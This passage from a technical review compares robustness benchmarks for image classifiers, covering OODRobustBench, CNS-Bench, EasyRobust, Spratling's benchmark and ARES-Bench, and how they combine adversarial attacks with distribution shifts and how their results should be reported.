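The benchmark has 23 dataset shifts: 15 common corruptions, four sets of new images for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet (ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet). It tests each model on the corruptions at five strengths, the four new sets for the model's own dataset and the ordinary test set, in 80 runs. Six more runs use ordinary images but change the attack. They cover a larger perturbation budget, a different norm, altered colours, slight spatial distortions and two attacks that limit how different the image looks rather than how much its pixel values change. With 86 runs for each of 706 models,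 the total is about 60,700 evaluations.

The table shows how many percentage points of robust accuracy the models lost on average.

| Dataset and training attack | Shifted images | Changed attack | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 20 | 42 | 31 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 27 | 22 | 24 |

The headline figures in the last column (18%, 31% and 24%) combine losses from unfamiliar attacks with losses from unfamiliar images. In the second row, most of the loss comes from unfamiliar attacks on ordinary images.

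Some of the loss on shifted images occurs because the models recognise fewer of them even without an attack. The next table separates this effect from the effect of the attack for four CIFAR-10 models. CARD-Deck and PLAT are two leading methods from RobustBench's corruption leaderboard.

| Model | Ordinary images | Shifted images | Ordinary, attacked | Shifted, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large WideResNet, adversarial training | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% |
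| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 83.4% | 64.6% | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| CARD-Deck | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| PLAT | 94.7% | 80.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Under attack, the WideResNet still correctly classifies 76% of the ordinary images it classified correctly before, but only 58% of the shifted ones. The shift therefore reduces the model's robustness to the attack as well as its accuracy.

The results for CARD-Deck and PLAT fill in some of the pairs of scores missing from RobustBench's separate lists. These two models are the most accurate of the four on shifted images and almost useless under attack. But nearly all the other models in the pool were built to resist attacks, so the benchmark provides little evidence of what models lose by gaining that resistance instead of being trained in the ordinary way. Matched pairs of models, like those in ARES-Bench, are better for measuring that loss.

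### What robustness on ordinary images predicts

For each shift, Li and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a model's score on shifted images from its score on ordinary ones:

$$R_{\text{shifted}}\approx a\,R_{\text{ordinary}}+b$$

For most dataset shifts, the line explained more than 90% of the variation in robust accuracy. The fit was equally good when both scores were clean accuracy. According to OODRobustBench's website, the RobustBench team had earlier found such lines for three CIFAR-10 shifts, but with only 39 models, all ResNets or WideResNets.

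The prediction failed when the two scores measured different things. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on ordinary images had no evident correlation with clean accuracy on shifted ones, and on ImageNet the correlation was weak. An adversarial score can predict how well a model resists attacks on shifted images, but it poorly predicts how accurately the model recognises those images when they are not attacked. This agrees with what Taori and colleagues found using a different method.

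Even for robust accuracy, the lines fitted less well for ImageNet-A, noise, fog, reduced contrast and a CIFAR-10 set of artistic renditions. These fits worsened when Li and colleagues left out the weaker models. The lines are therefore least reliable among the best models, which people most want to compare.

Robust accuracy predicted resistance to attacks with other budgets and norms fairly well, explaining at least 70% of the variation. But for CIFAR-10 models trained under $\ell_\infty$, it had almost no relationship with resistance to spatial distortions or to one of the two attacks that limit visible difference.

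Two training methods show how far individual models can depart from the trend. HAT lost 46 points of robust accuracy under Gaussian noise, compared with an average of nine, and fell from 22nd on ordinary images to 57th overall. HE rose from 70th to third because it scored 46.2% against the changed attacks, and the ranking averages that score with the one on attacked, shifted images. HE scored 32.4% on those images, about the same as other models at its level.

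In Li and colleagues' main comparison, the best model keeps 57% of its robust accuracy under shift and the worst keeps 58%. The best model loses more points, 30 against 18, which is why Li and colleagues describe the progress under shift as "diminishing returns". But between these two models, each extra point of robust accuracy on ordinary images comes with about 0.55 points under shift, and a straight line implies that this low return stays constant.

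They also extended the lines to a hypothetical model with perfect robustness on ordinary images:

$$\text{ceiling}=100a+b$$

The predicted ceilings for shifted images were 66% and 71% in the two CIFAR-10 settings and 43% on ImageNet. The slope for fog on ImageNet was about 0.1, so a ten-point gain in ordinary robust accuracy would bring a gain of only about one point in fog.

These ceilings are rough estimates. The best CIFAR-10 model in the comparison scores 70.7%, so the line has to be extended another 29 points to reach 100%. Some of the test images are also hard without any attack. Even the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L in ARES-Bench recognises less than a fifth of ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, and images that a model already gets wrong can't count towards its accuracy under attack. The ceilings are better evidence that robustness from existing methods carries over poorly to new images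 than that 43% is a real limit.

### Generating graded shifts

Test sets stay in use for years partly because new photographs take a long time to collect and label. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses test images generated with Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that turns text into pictures by removing noise step by step.

They first taught the generator a new "word" for each ImageNet category, so that its pictures would look more like ImageNet's. This raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on unshifted generated images from 68% to 74%. They then trained a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for every combination of category and shift. The adapter captures the difference between, say, "school bus" and "school bus in heavy snow" as a change to the generator's weights:

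$$\theta^{*}=\theta+s\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the original weights and $\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$ is the adapter's change to them. At $s=0$ the picture has no added snow, and a larger $s$ adds more. The team used the adapter only for the last 75% of the generation steps because the early steps fix the layout, so the bus stays in roughly the same place as the snow gets heavier.

The published set covers 100 categories and 14 shifts, at five strengths each. Eight shifts are styles, such as cartoons, tattoos and sculptures, and six are kinds of weather, such as fog and sandstorms. Including the unshifted versions, the set has 192,168 images.

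Because the strength is adjustable, a tester can look for the point at which a model first fails on a picture of category $c$:

$$s^{*}=\min\{s:\ f(X(s))\neq c\}$$

where $X(s)$ is the picture at strength $s$. This resembles the smallest successful perturbation budget in a robustness curve, with one difference. A larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows, but heavy snow doesn't include light snow. A model could fail in light snow and recover in heavier snow, and the first failure wouldn't show this.

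### How the rankings changed

Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers and found that their ranking can depend on the shift's strength. In the painting style, a plain Vision Transformer did best at low strength and worst at high strength, while for cartoons the ranking was the same at every strength. Failures built up gradually as snow got heavier, whereas many cartoon failures came suddenly at a strength of about 1.5.

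Some of the changes in rank may be noise. The team counted two models as different whenever their intervals of one standard error did not overlap, which is a lenient standard. Each shift has about 2,300 images at each strength, so a score near 70% has a standard error of about one point.

The next table gives some of the overall results. The measure is the rise in a model's error under the shifts divided by AlexNet's rise, so lower is better.

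| Model | Kind | Training | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba | Mamba-based | supervised | 0.574 |
| DeiT3-B | Transformer | supervised, modern recipe | 0.610 |
| ViT-B | Transformer | self-supervised (DINO), then fine-tuned | 0.636 |
| ConvNeXt-B | CNN | supervised | 0.686 |
| ViT-B | Transformer | supervised, with ImageNet-21K | 0.722 |
| ResNet-152 | CNN | supervised | 0.790 |
| ViT-B | Transformer | supervised | 0.926 |

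Dünkel and colleagues conclude that Mamba-style models are more robust than Transformers and CNNs, but one Mamba-based model, VMamba, is too few to support a general claim about the family. VMamba's lead over DeiT3-B is 0.036, while the gap between DeiT3-B and the plain supervised ViT-B, which have nearly the same architecture, is 0.316. The training recipe matters more than the architecture family, as it did in the earlier comparisons of Transformers and CNNs.

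### Errors that a generator introduces

When the shift is strong, the generator sometimes produces a picture that no longer shows the object. A picture without a bus can't test whether a model recognises buses, so Dünkel and colleagues built an automatic filter. It uses CLIP and DINOv2, a model trained only on images, to check whether the picture still matches the category's name and still resembles the unshifted version.

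On pictures that people had labelled, the filter caught 88% of those without the right object and discarded 12% of the good ones. A simpler filter based only on CLIP caught 90% but discarded 36% of the good ones. Many of the good pictures it discarded were hard, so the simpler filter made the classifier look more robust than it was. In a user study of the finished dataset, about 1% of the images still didn't show their category.

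Nearly every model will get that 1% of images wrong, so it probably matters less than the choice of filter. A filter that keeps images CLIP and DINOv2 can still interpret may favour models that learned in similar ways. This would be the opposite of the problem with ImageNet-A, whose filter removed everything its reference network could recognise. In the comparison of pre-training methods, a model trained with DINO, DINOv2's predecessor, did best. This may be a coincidence, but a second filter built from unrelated models would help to rule out bias.

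A generator can also change more than the tester intended. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that biases in CLIP's training data affect the pictures, so they can't attribute every failure to the snow or the cartoon style. Labels can also become ambiguous. ImageNet has a category called "comic book", which may explain some of the sudden failures on cartoons, because a model that gives this answer for a cartoon bus is arguably right but is marked wrong.

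To check realism, the team compared generated weather with OOD-CV, a set of real photographs labelled by weather type. A ResNet-50 trained on OOD-CV's training images stayed at about 95% accuracy on the generated images up to a strength of 1.5, then became less accurate from 2.0 onwards. The model still did better on the generated images than on the real photographs. Dünkel and colleagues think this is because the real photographs also differ in quality, size and noise. Generated weather may also be easier than real weather, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

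The evidence is better for styles, since fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on the generated images raised its accuracy on ImageNet-R by more than ten points. But Stable Diffusion was trained on web images, so it mostly produces kinds of pictures that already exist on the web. It can supply new images for testing ImageNet-trained classifiers, but not the unfamiliar kinds that LAION-C's artificial distortions aim to provide for web-trained models. CNS-Bench also includes no adversarial attacks, so it renews only the distribution-shift half of a joint benchmark.

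### Shared toolkits

*EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines AutoAttack with seven shifted ImageNet test sets, including ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. It packages the tests as software, so anyone can run them on a new model without waiting for a leaderboard's maintainers. The toolkit also includes 27 methods for making models more robust.

The package contains both tests, but the published results put adversarial scores in one table and shift scores in another, with different models in each. A reader therefore can't relate the two kinds of robustness any better than with two separate leaderboards.

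The results were also old when they appeared. Mao and colleagues posted the paper in March 2025 and presented a Swin-B with 47.42% accuracy under AutoAttack as state of the art. The *EasyRobust* release notes had announced that model in September 2022, and Liu and colleagues had reported 57.3% for a Swin-B in 2023. The paper's plans for future work still refer to conferences held in 2023.

Shared code doesn't guarantee matching scores either. Mao and colleagues retrained many published methods and compared their versions with the original developers' models. Their version of DrViT-S, a small Transformer, scored 20.8% on ImageNet-A, compared with 11.9% for the original. On ObjectNet, their version scored lower, at 20.5% compared with 26.5%. Looking up a model's robustness therefore requires knowing which trained version it is, as well as the name of the method.

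### What a single score hides

*A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (Spratling, 2023) gives each model a single score covering five kinds of image: clean, corrupted and adversarial images, objects from unknown categories, and unrecognisable patterns. A model may reject an image instead of classifying it. It gets credit for accepting an image that it classifies correctly, or for rejecting one that it would have got wrong. The benchmark sets the rejection threshold so that the model accepts 95% of the clean images it classifies correctly.

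Spratling averages scores within each kind of image before averaging across kinds, so that adding more datasets of unknown objects does not give them more weight in the result. This avoids a weakness of the ARES-Bench average, which gives extra weight to ordinary photographs because they make up three of its ten image sets.

Even a balanced average can hide a complete failure. A model that scores 95, 80, 0, 90 and 85 on the five kinds averages 70, as does one that scores 75, 70, 65, 70 and 70. But an attacker can defeat the first model every time by using the third kind. This matters in practice because Spratling found that models nearly always did worst on adversarial or unrecognisable images.

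The adversarial part of this score also differs from robust accuracy because a model can earn credit by rejecting an attacked image. An attack tailored to avoid rejection might lower the score. The suite is broad but contains no new photographs of known objects. Spratling lists ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R only as possible additions.

A single test set can change how two models rank on an average. The table uses Mao and colleagues' results for two ResNet-50s, one trained with AugMix and the other with extra images in the altered styles of Stylized-ImageNet.

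| Test set | AugMix | Stylized training images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 65.6% | 63.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 43.3% | 42.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 29.8% | 31.4% |
| ObjectNet | 17.2% | 16.2% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 12.3% | 59.4% |
| Average of six | 28.7% | 35.9% |
| Average without Stylized-ImageNet | 32.0% | 31.2% |

The second network leads by seven points on the six-set average but trails slightly when Stylized-ImageNet is excluded. Mao and colleagues attribute its 59.4% score on Stylized-ImageNet to an overlap between the training and test images. Averages can also hide disagreements between types of test. For example, Tang and colleagues found opposite rankings under AutoAttack and on ImageNet-C.

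### What renewal costs

Strong attacks on large models take so much computation that testers often use few images. Liu and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images per model, as did Spratling for large networks. Mao and colleagues used 5,000. Halving the standard error takes four times as many images. For a model with 50% robust accuracy, the standard error is about 1.6 points with 1,000 images and 0.7 points with 5,000.

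Attacking shifted images multiplies the computation needed. Li and colleagues ran 80 attacks per model. They found AutoAttack impractical for that many runs, so they used MM5, which is about 32 times faster. Their 80 runs therefore took about as much computation as two and a half AutoAttack runs on the same number of images.

MM5 seems almost as accurate as AutoAttack. One of the CIFAR-10 defences that Croce and Hein tested, adversarial training with extra unlabelled images, scores 59.8% under MM5 and 59.5% under AutoAttack. A difference of that size could change the order of closely ranked models, so a ranking shouldn't mix scores from the two attacks.

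Keeping the pool of models current is also hard, because Wang points out that adversarial training is difficult to scale up. This is especially true for a joint benchmark, since a matched comparison requires two versions of each new architecture, one with adversarial training and one without.

Every change to a benchmark also makes old scores harder to compare with new ones. If maintainers replace the photographs and the average score falls by five points, the new photographs may be harder or the new models may be worse. Maintainers can distinguish these explanations by running some old models on both versions. RobustBench limits the problem for adversarial tests by keeping AutoAttack scores alongside those from tailored attacks.

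Test images can also leak into training data, as the stylised images did. A generator can produce new images after each leak, whereas keeping a test set private would stop only exact copies from leaking. But Dünkel and colleagues publish their adapters as well as their images, so developers can use the adapters to make unlimited training data that resembles the test. Withholding the adapters would keep the scores reliable for longer but make the benchmark harder for others to check.

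### How ARES-Bench has aged

Liu and colleagues promised public leaderboards when they introduced ARES-Bench in February 2023, after criticising other benchmarks for failing to keep up. They put the leaderboards on a Tsinghua University website and the code on GitHub.

The code's GitHub repository, thu-ml's *ARES 2.0*, was last updated on 15 October 2023, according to a record from March 2025. In the introduction on its page, thu-ml asks users to cite the 2020 benchmark by Dong and colleagues and doesn't mention the 2023 one. The leaderboards are on a separate site and could have been updated more recently, but it is unconfirmed whether they have gained any models since 2023.

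ARES-Bench's claim to the best adversarial robustness on ImageNet lasted about a year. In 2024, Wang reported that a very large Vision Transformer, trained on the web-scale dataset DataComp-1B, beat the previous $\ell_\infty$ record under AutoAttack by 11.4 points. If that record was RobustBench's 59.56% for Liu and colleagues' Swin-L, the new one is about 71%. The journal version of ARES-Bench appeared in 2025.

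The benchmark's ranking goes out of date as soon as someone trains a better model, but some of its other results last much longer. Liu and colleagues compared 11 architectures with and without adversarial training and found that it lowered ObjectNet accuracy for all of them. That finding may not extend to a model trained on a billion web images, but it still holds for those 11.

### What a result should report

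A robustness score stays useful for longer if readers can tell exactly what the testers measured. At a minimum, a result should include:

- The date of the test, as well as the date of publication. The EasyRobust scores were more than two years old when the paper appeared.
- The exact model and its training data, including pre-training and synthetic images. Without this, readers can't tell whether a test set was unfamiliar to the model, or whether a gain came from the architecture or the recipe.
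- Clean accuracy, measured with the same image processing. Readers need it to judge whether a model handles a shift unusually well or is simply more accurate on everything.
- The attack's name, version and settings, the number of images, and a curve of accuracy against perturbation budget, as Dong and colleagues recommended.
- A separate score for each shift, with its unit and, where the shift has several strengths, a score for each strength. Anyone can calculate an average from these scores, but nobody can recover them from an average.
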